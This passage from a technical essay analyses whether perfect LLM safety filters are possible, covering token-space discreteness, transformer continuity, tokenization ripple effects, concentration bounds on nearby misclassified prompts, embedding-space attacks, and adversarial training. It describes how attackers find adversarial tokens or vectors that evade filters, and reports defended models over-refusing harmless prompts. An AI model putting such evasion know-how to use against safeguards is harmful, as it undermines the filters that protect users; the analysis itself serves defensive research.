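Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for defenses that change safe scores slightly. If D changes the score of every safe input by at most ε, then some input that originally scored τ still scores at least τ − ε. In the two-token example, the largest change to a safe score approaches 1/6 as x approaches 0.5, so some boundary point must still score at least 1/3. The only boundary point is 0.5, and D sends it to exactly 1/3. The relaxed theorem therefore holds with equality, and the defense is still complete.

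The defender can also use the extension theorem. For prompts of a fixed length, the replacement filter assigns a list of vectors to each token sequence. (If s is shorter than the other prompts, assume that the software pads it.) Each coordinate of that list is a real-valued function on a finite set of token sequences, so it is continuous, and we can extend it to the whole vector space. Together, the extended coordinates form a continuous map that is defined on a connected space and agrees with the perfect filter at every token sequence.

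Such a map may have unsafe outputs at points between the tokens, and in some cases it must. Suppose there are three tokens at 0, 1 and 2, and only the middle one is unsafe. Any continuous D on the interval from 0 to 2 that leaves 0 and 2 unchanged must take every value in between, so it sends some point to the unsafe token at 1. For example, if D sends everything from 0 to 1 to 0 and then rises in a straight line to 2, it sends 1.5 to 1. All three tokens still have safe outputs, but an attacker who can submit the vector 1.5 gets an unsafe one. In more than one dimension, there might be a path of safe vectors around the unsafe token, but this isn't guaranteed.

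A finite set of points has volume zero, so the persistent unsafe region from the previous section can have positive volume and still contain no token sequence. If it does contain one, people can send a prompt that the defense leaves unsafe. A designer who insists on a gentle, continuous rewrite of the embeddings could run into this problem. To show that it happens in practice, someone would have to find such a region in a real vector space and a token sequence inside it. The paper's estimates for Llama-3-8B don't do this, because they come from the grid of ratings.

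### Discrete defenses on the grid

The grid of ratings includes a test of discrete defenses. Bhatt and colleagues started from the 66 unsafe cells and tried a series of these defenses, each with a larger permitted step than the one before. The number of unsafe cells fell to 55 with the smallest step, then to 47, 29, 3 and 0 as the step grew, and stayed at 0 for the largest step.

The paper's smooth defense left 68 cells unsafe, two more than doing nothing, while a discrete defense permitted large enough steps left none, as we should expect on a finite set. In the sweep, the smallest step removed only 11 of the 66 unsafe cells, and the two stages that brought the count from 47 down to 3 removed 44. If each defense succeeds whenever a safe cell is within its permitted step, most of the unsafe cells were some distance from the nearest safe one.

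The sweep is only weak evidence about real filters. The group had already measured the harm score of each filled cell, so it could look up which destinations were safe. The grid also doesn't specify how to rewrite the text. The zeros confirm that a perfect rule exists for a finite table of known scores, but they don't measure how well any rule would work on an unscored prompt.

### Knowing the score of every prompt

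The replacement filter has the same limitation. It exists as a mathematical function for every finite prompt space, but to run it we need to know for each prompt x whether f(x) is below τ.

For the toy model, we could find this out by running it on all 88,741 prompts, judging the responses, and storing a yes or no for each. A real model has far too many possible prompts for this.

*Limitations & Counter-examples* also warns designers that giving up continuity doesn't spare them the work of defense. The warning is based on a comparison between an attacker and a defender who checks every cell of a grid. If each step of an attack raises the harm score by at least 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker needs at most 100 steps, however many dimensions the grid has. With 25 divisions per dimension, the defender has to check 625 cells in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in ten. The comparison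 assumes that the attacker always finds an improving step and that the defender can't generalise from one cell to another. The authors acknowledge that a learned defense may be able to generalise and so avoid this work.

*From Discrete to Continuous* claims that "more data is worse, not better" for the defender, because a larger set of known unsafe prompts reveals a larger region where defenses must fail. But more data helps a filter that looks up each prompt's label, since it handles every correctly labelled prompt without error. The difficulty is that almost all prompts will never be labelled.

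A practical filter therefore has to estimate f. In the row of eleven points with τ = 0.55, suppose a replacement filter estimates f as 0.5 at point 7, where the true value is 0.7, and as 0.6 at point 3, where the true value is 0.3. The filter lets the unsafe point 7 through and replaces the harmless point 3. It is still continuous, but it is neither complete nor utility-preserving.

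## How far apart safe and unsafe prompts lie when counted in edits

A filter that estimates harm from similar prompts tends to treat similar prompts alike, so it matters how similar a safe and an unsafe prompt can be. When the set of prompts is finite, we can measure similarity by counting single-token edits. A chain of these edits connects any two token sequences, since one can delete every token of the first and then insert those of the second.

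Being able to reach every sequence one edit at a time is a weaker property than topological connectedness, because the sequences are still isolated points. Each sequence also has many neighbours, meaning sequences one edit away. The toy sequence [13, 14], which spells `lower`, has 83: 32 by replacement, 49 by insertion and 2 by deletion. For a 100-token prompt in the largest K2-Horizon model, replacements alone give about 25 million.

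### Where a chain crosses the threshold

Bhatt and colleagues prove a simple fact about such chains, the discrete intermediate value theorem. Suppose the prompts in a chain have scores f(0), f(1), …, f(n+1), where the first is below τ and the last is at least τ. Then for some i,

f(i) < τ and f(i+1) ≥ τ.

For the proof, let i be the largest index with f(i) < τ. The last score is at least τ, so i is not the end of the chain. The next prompt's score is at least τ because i is the largest such index.

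For example, three edits lead from `lower` to `newer`:

[13, 14] → [9, 14] → [1, 9, 14] → [4, 1, 9, 14],

which spell `lower`, `wer`, `ewer` and `newer`. Suppose a model gives them harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and τ is 0.5. The chain crosses the threshold between `wer` and `ewer`, which are one edit apart. Any other chain from `lower` to `newer` also crosses somewhere.

None of these prompts scores exactly 0.5. A continuous score would have to take that value somewhere on an unbroken line, but it can jump over it on a chain of separate prompts. The jump can be large. In the grid of ratings for gpt-3.5-turbo, Bhatt and colleagues counted ten cells as boundary cells, and even the closest to τ scored 0.375 away from it. They say this gap vanishes as the grid becomes finer. That may be true of ratings, but no finer grid exists between two prompts that differ by one token.

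The theorem implies that a perfect filter must accept one prompt and reject the other in some pair of neighbouring prompts, but it doesn't imply that this is hard. For example, a filter that rejects any prompt containing reserved token 15 accepts [13, 14] and rejects [13, 15]. A wrapper defense can also map both neighbours to the same prompt, as the clipping filter does.

The theorem is more of a problem for filters whose scores change slowly. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) defines a Lipschitz constant for functions of token sequences as a limit on how much the output can change per replaced token. Suppose a filter rejects prompts that score 0.5 or more, and one edit changes its score by at most 0.02. If it correctly judges a safe prompt and an unsafe prompt that are one edit apart, both scores must be within 0.02 of the cut-off. No method can certify that either decision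 would stay the same under every possible single edit.

### What continuity means for a transformer

Current language models are mostly decoder-only transformers, neural networks that read a prompt from left to right and compute a probability for each possible next token. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that changing a small enough fraction of the tokens has little effect on these probabilities. They use the relative Hamming distance, the fraction of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Two 200-token prompts that differ in three positions are 0.015 apart.

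Their theorem applies to pairs of prompts with the same length and the same last token. For every tolerance t > 0, there is a fraction r > 0 such that if two such prompts differ in at most a fraction r of their positions, each next-token probability differs by at most t. The fraction r depends on the model and on t, but not on the length of the prompts. Chat systems usually meet the last-token condition because their templates end every prompt in the same way. In the toy system, the last token is always 16.

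The proof follows the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let tokens influence each other. For each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average over that position and all earlier ones. If the inputs are bounded, every weight lies between two positive constants c and C. In a prompt of n tokens, one position's share of the average at the last position is therefore at most C/(cn), which is small when n is large. Early positions are harder to handle because they average over only a few tokens and can change a lot, but the proof shows that there are too few of them to matter at the last position.

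The theorem assumes that the positional encoding, the numbers that mark each token's position, stays within fixed bounds however long the prompt gets. According to Pasten and colleagues, the common sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this condition. The theorem does not cover some absolute encodings or models that scale their attention scores with the logarithm of the prompt length.

The proof gives no useful value for r, and the ratio C/c can be enormous. Attention weights are normally exponentials of a score, so if the scores range from −10 to 10, C/c is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound then allows a single token to dominate the average in a prompt of any realistic length. For a model with a maximum prompt length N, the theorem is trivially true of every function, because we can choose r below 1/N, and then no two different prompts of equal length are close enough for the theorem to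 apply. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on measurements.

In one experiment, Pasten and colleagues gave language models a short instruction followed by a sequence of 190 zeros, and then 100 altered copies at each rate of change. They chose the altered positions at random but never altered the last digit. No model changed its next token on any of the 100 copies with one digit altered, and all but two models also kept the same next token on every copy with nine digits altered. Changes had the most effect near the end of the sequence and almost none near the start.

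Ignoring one stray digit in a long row of zeros is usually sensible, so a second experiment used pairs of prompts that required different answers. Each pair asked whether a Python function contained a syntax error, and the two versions differed by a single token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the difference in 21% of the 100 pairs, and phi-4 in none. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test can't distinguish insensitivity to one token from a poor grasp of Python. Still, it shows that a model can give the same answer to two prompts that differ by one token and have opposite correct answers.

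This matters for filters that are language models. Suppose a transformer filter answers "safe" or "unsafe" with one token, and we want the probability of the correct answer to exceed that of the wrong one by at least 0.2 on every prompt. Let t = 0.05, and let r be the corresponding fraction. Take a safe and an unsafe prompt of the same length in the same template. Replacing the user's tokens one at a time turns the first into the second, so two consecutive prompts in this chain lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

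If the prompts have at least 1/r tokens, these neighbours differ in at most a fraction r of their positions. Each of the two probabilities changes by at most 0.05 from one neighbour to the other, so the lead of one answer over the other changes by at most 0.1. An answer that leads by 0.2 on one prompt therefore still leads on the other, and the filter gives both prompts the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

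Unlike the theorem about connected spaces, this combination of the two results applies directly to token sequences. But it doesn't apply if the filter's maximum prompt length is below 1/r, or if we accept answers with a very narrow lead. It also doesn't cover a filter that reasons for longer when the prompt is longer, or a program that only scans for forbidden tokens.

### Isolated patterns

The paper's second theorem concerns infinite sequences. A transformer eventually learns such a sequence if, from some point on, it always ranks the correct next token ahead of every other token by at least some fixed margin. Pasten and colleagues prove that every learned sequence is isolated, meaning that some region around it contains no other learned sequences except those that differ from it in only finitely many places.

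For example, a sequence of zeros and a sequence whose ones are separated by longer and longer blocks of zeros differ infinitely often, but the fraction of positions at which they differ shrinks towards zero. No transformer of this kind can eventually learn both. Such a transformer also can't learn every repeating pattern, because a pattern with a single 1 in every k digits gets arbitrarily close to the sequence of zeros as k grows. When the group asked Llama-2-7B to continue such patterns, it succeeded when the period was short and failed beyond a critical length, which seemed to increase when the prompt showed more repetitions.

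Isolation in this sense is a property of a model's behaviour, unlike topological isolation, and it arises because the model gives similar outputs for nearby sequences. If a filter answers confidently and correctly on one family of long prompts, that can prevent it from doing so on another family that differs from the first at only a small fraction of positions. So even though token sequences are separate from one another, a transformer may not be able to tell them apart.

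### One character can change several tokens

Most users edit characters and not tokens. A chain of character edits also joins any two strings, so the discrete intermediate value theorem applies to strings too, and some safe string is one character away from one that isn't safe. But two strings that are close in characters may be further apart in tokens, and the reverse can also happen. The toy tokenizer gives examples of both:

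| Change | Token sequences | Character edits | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lower` to `tower` | [13, 14] to [8, 5, 9, 14] | 1 | 3 |
| `lower` to `der` | [13, 14] to [0, 14] | 3 | 1 |
| `lower` to its letter-by-letter spelling | [13, 14] to [3, 5, 9, 1, 6, 10] | 0 | 6 |

In the first row, replacing the `l` prevents the merges that produce `low`, so one token becomes three. The last row applies only to someone who can submit token numbers directly.

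Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, asked whether a local change to a text requires only a local update of its tokens. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, shows that the answer depends on the merge rules. In one example with six rules, the text is n copies of `aabb`, each of which becomes one token. Adding a single `b` at the front turns these into n copies of `baab` followed by a `b`, which changes every token and takes n + 1 token edits. With this tokenizer, the number of token edits caused by adding one character can therefore grow without limit as the text gets longer.

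The example relies on an unusual order of rules, in which a later merge produces a piece that an earlier merge uses. If every rule that produces a piece comes before every rule that uses it, Nidhögg proves that one character edit causes at most

(m + 1)(m + 2)/2

token edits, where m is the number of merge rules. The toy tokenizer meets this condition and has four rules, so the limit is 15. GPT-2's merge table also meets it, but with about 50,000 rules the limit is more than a billion tokens, far longer than any prompt the model could read.

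Adding one character can move every token boundary while barely changing the list of tokens. Suppose the only rule merges `a` with `a`. A row of 1,000 `a`s becomes 500 tokens. Putting one more `a` at the front adds just one token to the list but shifts every old boundary by one character. GPT-2's merge table contains 244 rules that can merge a token with a copy of itself. These results consider the merge table alone. Real tokenizers usually split the text into words and similar pieces before merging, which keeps most changes local, and Nidhögg doesn't model that step.

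*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares random character replacements with the removal of whole words. At the same rate of corruption, character noise caused 4 to 10 times as many token edits. Part of this difference arises because one rate counts characters and the other counts words. Replacing 10% of characters alters about 41% of five-letter words, while removing 10% of words affects only 10% of them. The ratio therefore overstates how many more token edits an altered word causes than a removed one.

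Token edits are also an imperfect measure of how much a prompt has changed for the model. Tao and colleagues found that removing an important word changes a model's representation of a text more than respelling one does, even when the token distance is the same. Two prompts can therefore be far apart in tokens but almost identical in meaning, or the reverse.

The trilemma's companion website claims that tokenizers vary "continuously on edits of the input". In terms of Lipschitz constants, this is correct for merge tables in the right order, though the proven constant for a real table is too large to be useful. The claim is also roughly correct for typical edits, since most of them change only a few tokens, but neither version of it makes the prompt space connected.

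### Random prompts and their distance from a bad one

A crossing between safe and unsafe prompts might be far from any prompt that people send. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give an upper bound on this distance without assuming that the space is connected. They use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't extremely small.

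Suppose we draw a prompt of n tokens at random, choosing each token independently of the others. Let S be a set of bad prompts that such a draw hits with probability ε, and let h(x) be the number of tokens we must replace in x to reach S. Replacing one token changes h by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function with this property. If a is the average value of h, then for every b ≥ 0

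Pr[h ≤ a − b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n).

The bound on the distance takes two steps.

1. Set b = a. The left side is then the probability that h = 0, which is ε. So ε ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and solving for a gives a ≤ √(n/2)·√ln(1/ε).
2. Apply the inequality to −h, which gives Pr[h ≥ a + b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n). The right side equals δ if b = √(n/2)·√ln(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, a random prompt is therefore within

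√(n/2)·(√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

replacements of S.

For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, √(n/2) is about 22.36 and each of the other roots is about 2.146, so the bound is about 96. If 1% of random 1,000-token prompts are bad, at least 99% of them are within 96 replacements of a bad one. Allowing insertions and deletions cannot increase the distance. The bound grows with the square root of the prompt's length, from about 30 replacements for 100 tokens to about 960 for 100,000. As a share of the prompt, it falls from about 30% to less than 1%.

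The bound grows slowly as bad prompts become rarer. For 1,000 tokens, it rises from 96 to about 166 when ε falls from one in a hundred to one in a trillion. But it becomes useless when bad prompts are extremely rare. If S contains a single prompt and all sequences over a large vocabulary are equally likely, the formula gives a distance greater than n, although n replacements are always enough.

S can be any set of prompts. If it is the set of unsafe prompts, the result implies that most random prompts are close to an unsafe one, but a filter could still classify all of them correctly. Mahloujifar and colleagues mainly take S to be the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In that case, if a filter errs on 1% of random 1,000-token prompts, almost all such prompts are within 96 replacements of one it misclassifies. For a perfect filter, S is empty and the bound doesn't apply, so the result is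 compatible with the perfect replacement filter on a finite set.

The result shows only that a nearby error exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can also find such errors when the coordinates are independent, even if the initial error rate is fairly small. But replacing 96 of 1,000 tokens can change what a prompt asks for, and some of the errors may be harmless prompts that the filter blocks. The distance also matters less for someone who can write the whole prompt than for someone who controls only part of it.

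A more serious limitation is that the tokens of real text aren't independent. Grammar, topic and repetition make tokens depend on each other, and tokens drawn independently would almost never form readable text. Strong dependence can make the bound fail. Suppose half of all prompts consist of 1,000 copies of token 0, the other half consist of 1,000 copies of token 1, and only the second kind is bad. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 67 replacements, but every good prompt is 1,000 replacements away from the bad one.

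Not every kind of dependence has this effect. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that random orderings of a fixed list also concentrate under Hamming distance, even though each item's place depends on the others. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) uses a model closer to text, in which many tokens carry no information about the correct label. Some of these tokens still become associated with a label by chance, and the paper bounds how many of them must be inserted to change a classifier's prediction. The model uses the occurrence probabilities of single tokens and captures little of how words depend on each other. Applying the figure of 96 to real prompts would require showing that natural text concentrates in a similar way. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the corresponding question about natural images to future work.

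## Vectors between the tokens, and who can send them

Counting edits treats every token replacement as equally large. But the model turns tokens into vectors, and some vectors are much closer together than others. There are also vectors that belong to no token, such as (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway between the toy model's vectors for `low` and `er·`.

The model can still compute an output for that point. After the look-up, a transformer only does arithmetic on lists of numbers, and no step checks whether a vector came from the table. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, accordingly describe the transformer as a continuous function on the whole vector space, although in ordinary use it only receives the vectors of tokens. If the next-token probabilities vary continuously, so does the average harm score of the model's responses. (Mixture-of-experts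 models, which pass each vector to a few of many subnetworks, are an exception, because their output can jump when the choice of subnetwork changes.)

It is therefore reasonable to describe the prompt space as connected for someone who can send any vector. How much this matters depends on how models respond to vectors between tokens, how far apart the tokens are, and who can send such vectors.

### What models do between two embeddings

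A model could produce nonsense when given vectors that did not appear in its training. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested this on six open models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). In one experiment they took vectors along the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and put them into questions. Llama 3's answer to whether these things are red changed smoothly from yes to no along the line, while its answer to whether they are a fruit stayed yes.

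When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 answered "green" for vectors in the middle between apples and bananas. They conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that both fruits can be green, so a mixture favours the colour they share. Either way, the responses were sensible, and attempts to repeat the word showed no sign that the intermediate vector stood for a third word.

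A second experiment changed how long a token lasts. The group gave each token a duration dₖ and multiplied its attention weight by it. If vₖ is the vector that the token contributes and sₖ its attention score, the weighted average becomes

y = Σ dₖ·exp(sₖ)·vₖ / Σ dₖ·exp(sₖ).

If every duration is 1, this is an ordinary attention layer. Two tokens with equal scores then have weights of 1/2 each. Halving the duration of the second changes the weights to 2/3 and 1/3. It also shifts the later tokens to earlier positions, because a token's position is the sum of the durations before it.

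Llama 3 was given a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentions. With ordinary durations, it answered 4. As the durations of the four words shrank together, its most likely answer fell through 3 and 2 to 1. The group repeated this on 200 counting tasks. A model that simply counted tokens would give the same answer at every duration. On average, the six models gave 2.9 times as many distinct answers as that, ranging from 1.85 times for Mistral to 3.6 times for Llama 2. These results exclude about a fifth of the combinations of task and model, because the tokenizer split the repeated word into several tokens.

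The comparison with a single fixed answer is lenient. With a shorter duration, the repeated words receive less attention, so the answer should change somewhat even if the model has no notion of half a word. The answers were mostly plausible counts, which is stronger evidence. When the group included only answers between 1 and the true number, the ratio was still 2.7.

A straight path joins two lists of vectors only if they have the same length. Allowing durations to vary as well puts prompts of all lengths in one connected space, because shrinking a token's duration to zero removes its contribution to every other position, and the calculation becomes that of a prompt without the token. The experiments stopped at a tenth of the normal duration. Only someone who controls the program that runs the model can set durations, since this requires changing the positions and the attention weights.

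### How the tokens are arranged

The theorem might also apply to something smaller than the whole vector space. Perhaps the tokens lie on a smooth, connected surface of possible meanings, and the gaps between them are filled by meanings that have no word. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that data lie near such a surface.

Robinson and colleagues tested the hypothesis by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a two-dimensional sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by about four, and in three dimensions by about eight. If the tokens lie on a smooth surface, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension. They reject the hypothesis at a token if the slope changes by a statistically significant amount.

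| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Tokens at which the test rejects a smooth surface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a single failure rules out a smooth surface through all the tokens, unless the surface bends more sharply than the test assumes. The other tokens pass, but that doesn't show that the surface is smooth there. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but differ in which tokens fail, so the arrangement of the tokens depends on how each model was trained.

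Robinson and colleagues also point to earlier work in which some tokens had a neighbourhood of dimension zero, and infer that the token subspace is disconnected. This tells us more than the fact that any finite set is disconnected. Evenly spaced points on a line are also isolated, but their spacing suggests a line, whereas a token with no close neighbours doesn't suggest any surface. The finding is therefore evidence against a connected surface of tokens. It doesn't restrict someone who can send vectors, because the model also computes an output for vectors in the gaps between tokens.

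*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Distance here is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the closest pair is 0.030 apart. The paper studies perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, at most a fifteenth of that smallest distance, so the region they cover around each token contains no other token.

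### Safety over a region of vectors

If we could prove that f(v) < τ for every list of vectors v in some region B, then every token sequence whose embeddings lie in B would be safe. The reverse doesn't hold, because all the token sequences in B could be safe while some list of vectors between them is not.

The usefulness of such a proof for text depends on how many token sequences B contains. For a prompt of 100 tokens, B could include every list of vectors in which each vector has moved by at most r.

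- If no other token lies within r of any of them, B contains only the original prompt.
- If exactly one other token lies within r of each, B contains 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, prompts.

For BERT-tiny, a proof at r = 0.001 would not cover replacing even one token. At r = 0.106, about half of the positions in a typical prompt would have at least one alternative token, so the region would contain at least 2⁵⁰ prompts, or about a quadrillion. But the larger region also contains far more vectors that no token sequence produces. If the model is unsafe at any of these, the proof fails, even if every prompt in the region is safe.

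### The rounding gap

An attacker with a copy of an open model can search for a harmful vector by following the gradient of the model's output. To use that vector against a service that accepts only text, they would have to replace it with a token, most obviously the nearest one.

In the toy model, suppose that (0.9, 0.2) has an unwanted effect that survives changes of up to 0.1. The nearest token, `low` at (1, 0), is about 0.22 away, so rounding destroys the effect. According to *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), the rounding error in real models is also often larger than the change the effect can survive.

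Small perturbations can disappear when embeddings are rounded to tokens. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbs embeddings to help a model learn new tasks rather than attack it. Rounding each perturbed vector to the token with the most similar direction returned the original token at every position in every task, as we would expect if the perturbations are much smaller than the gaps between tokens.

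Instead of rounding a vector, an attacker can search among the tokens directly, which is harder in theory. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious entries in the memory of AI agents, proves that finding the best token sequence for evading its detector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the attacker can choose any vectors, the same problem can be solved efficiently within any region where the same units of the network are active. But NP-hardness concerns the best solution in the worst case, and an attacker only needs one that is good enough. Searches among tokens succeed against real models, often in more than half of attempts if the model has no special training.

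A token sequence that works may still be impossible to type. The toy tokenizer never produces the six-token spelling of `lower`, so nobody can send it as text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for measuring the robustness of language models, checks for such unreachable sequences by tokenizing the whole conversation at once. Earlier tools checked the attacker's text on its own, so they missed merges between it and the surrounding text. In 3,000 runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, the stricter check found 2% more unreachable sequences, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of them. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older checks were unreachable.

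The stricter check, together with other corrections to the tokenization, raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28% on some models. A likely reason is that the search no longer pursued prompts that would change before reaching the model. Earlier evaluations may therefore have underestimated what a text-only attacker can do.

### Training on vectors that no user can send

Developers can also use the vectors between tokens for defense. Adversarial training teaches a model to respond safely by exposing it to attacks. With text attacks, this takes a lot of compute because each training example requires a long search among tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced that search with a much faster one among vectors.

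For each harmful request, their method looks for small shifts of the embeddings that make a harmful answer as likely as possible. No embedding may move by more than a fixed radius, set at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The method then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the shifted embeddings. To keep the model useful, it also trains the model on ordinary questions or penalizes it for drifting away from the original model.

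Training on shifted embeddings took at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method based on token searches, and it also protected against text attacks. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 10% of the time against a version of Zephyr-7B trained this way, and 40% of the time against one trained with the token searches. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned one model the same way but without shifting the embeddings, its robustness didn't improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's losses under vector attacks and under token attacks. The p-value of 0.0075 suggests that this figure is based on only four models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

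This transfer to text is surprising because the shifted vectors hardly ever correspond to text. The training doesn't cover the attacks users can send, so any protection against them has to come from how the model generalises beyond the small region around each prompt.

*MixAT* (2025) found that training on shifted embeddings alone gives only partial protection against text attacks. It ran several text attacks on each harmful request and counted the model as failing if any succeeded. Without a defense, Zephyr-7B failed on 100% of the requests and Llama 3 8B on 90%. After the training, Zephyr still failed on 67.5% or 70%, depending on the trained version, and Llama 3 on 82.5%.

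The paper's proposed method first rewrites the request in words, then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten text. This reduced failures to less than 20%, and to 15% for Zephyr. Training on the rewritten texts without the shift left Zephyr at 77.5%, so the improvement required both steps. The method also made the models more reluctant to answer harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, Zephyr's score fell from 98.8 to 74.0 and Llama 3's from 98.0 to 40.0.

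Later work tries to explain or extend this transfer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result that training against adversarial suffixes of a given length can protect against quadratically longer ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes variants that perturb the model's intermediate layers, even further from anything a user types.

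The first theoretical explanation comes from Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a simplified transformer that sees N solved examples of a linear regression problem and has to solve another. An attacker may change the last M examples by up to ρ each. If training used perturbations of radius ε in the embedding space, the expected error under attack is at most

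O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. For example, if σ_min is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the fraction.

Fu and Wang take this as a clear explanation of why the training works, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, the singular values are those of the trained model and may change with ε, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a lower bound for a larger radius. Second, and more important for text, the examples in their model are vectors of real numbers both before and after the embedding, so the theorem doesn't cover the step from vectors to a finite list of tokens.

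Their experiments do use text. Across six models, GCG, a widely used token-search attack, succeeded 11% to 85% of the time before training on shifted embeddings and 3% to 24% afterwards. But the models also became less useful. Against a fixed reference model, Mistral 7B won 91% of comparisons before the training and 16% after it. A variant of the training that keeps the singular values similar to each other preserved more usefulness. Vicuna-7B won 65% of its comparisons with this variant, 37% with the standard method and 77% before either.

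All these tests used open models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 32 billion parameters. They show that training on vectors can make successful text attacks much rarer, but not that it rules them out.

### Who can send vectors

Most attackers can't send vectors because a typical service only accepts strings. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) therefore calls attacks in the embedding space impractical in the real world, though it recommends them to developers as a quick test. Attackers can send vectors to open models, and in that setting *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) judged attacks with vectors considerably more powerful than attacks with tokens. Marro and colleagues note that Hugging Face's standard software accepts embeddings directly, so sending vectors takes no special tools.

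A person who runs the model on their own machine can also leave out the filter, so no wrapper defense constrains them, whether or not the prompt space is disconnected. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, has an option that lets a server accept vectors from other people. Its documentation advises operators to enable the option only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the server. A filter on characters or tokens is useless against these requests, because they contain neither.

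Some experimental models produce such vectors themselves. While reasoning, they feed a hidden vector back in as the next input instead of first choosing a token. The user can't set that vector directly. If the calculation involves no randomness, a finite number of prompts can lead to only a finite number of these vectors. But the vectors may lie anywhere between the tokens, and a filter that reads the model's reasoning as text can't check them.

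Byte-level models, such as the converted Qwen model, make no difference here, because their users can only send bytes.

### Images and sound

Many current models accept images, which gives ordinary users much finer control over the vectors. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. The model typically processes these alongside the text embeddings, but a token filter doesn't examine the image vectors.

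Suppose an encoder takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value. That makes 150,528 values, so the number of possible images is

256¹⁵⁰'⁵²⁸,

a number with 362,508 digits. The set of images is therefore finite and disconnected, and what held for token sequences holds here too: the theorem doesn't apply, and a perfect replacement filter exists on paper.

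Images are the classic case of adversarial inputs. *MixAT* notes that subtle changes to an image can drastically change a model's output, for example to a wrong label. In 2023, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* described robustness on continuous inputs as a problem unsolved for a decade.

An image has many more close neighbours than a prompt. If we scale the colour values to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Changing every value by at most one level is usually invisible. For an image without values at either end of the scale, such changes give 3¹⁵⁰'⁵²⁸ variants, which has 71,821 digits when written out. In BERT-tiny, the region of radius 0.001 around a prompt contains no other prompt.

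Many tiny changes can also add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values, and the average size of a weight is 0.01. If every value moves by one level in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

Each value contributes at most a tiny fraction of this. Over short distances, real image models often behave much like weighted sums, although they are not.

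Sound is similar. Each sample in a 16-bit recording can take one of 65,536 levels, and the speech considered here has 16,000 samples per second. The set of possible recordings of a given length is finite, but the steps between levels are even finer than those in an image.

### Spacing and disconnection

The same reasoning applies to everything a computer can process. Even the "continuous" vectors inside a model are stored in a finite number of bits. In a 16-bit format, each coordinate has at most 65,536 possible values, so the toy model has at most about 4.3 billion possible two-coordinate vectors. Strictly speaking, all digital input spaces are discrete, and the theorem about connected spaces doesn't apply to them.

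Disconnection alone does not provide security, because image models and open models whose users can send vectors also have disconnected input spaces and are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Security depends on how far apart the inputs are, relative to how quickly the harm score and the filter can change. A short calculation shows how the theorem's conclusion holds again as the spacing shrinks.

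Suppose a chain of inputs leads from a safe one to an unsafe one in steps of length at most s. As in the previous section, some safe input x on the chain must have a successor y with a score of at least τ. Let L and K again be the Lipschitz constants of the harm score f and of a utility-preserving defense D.

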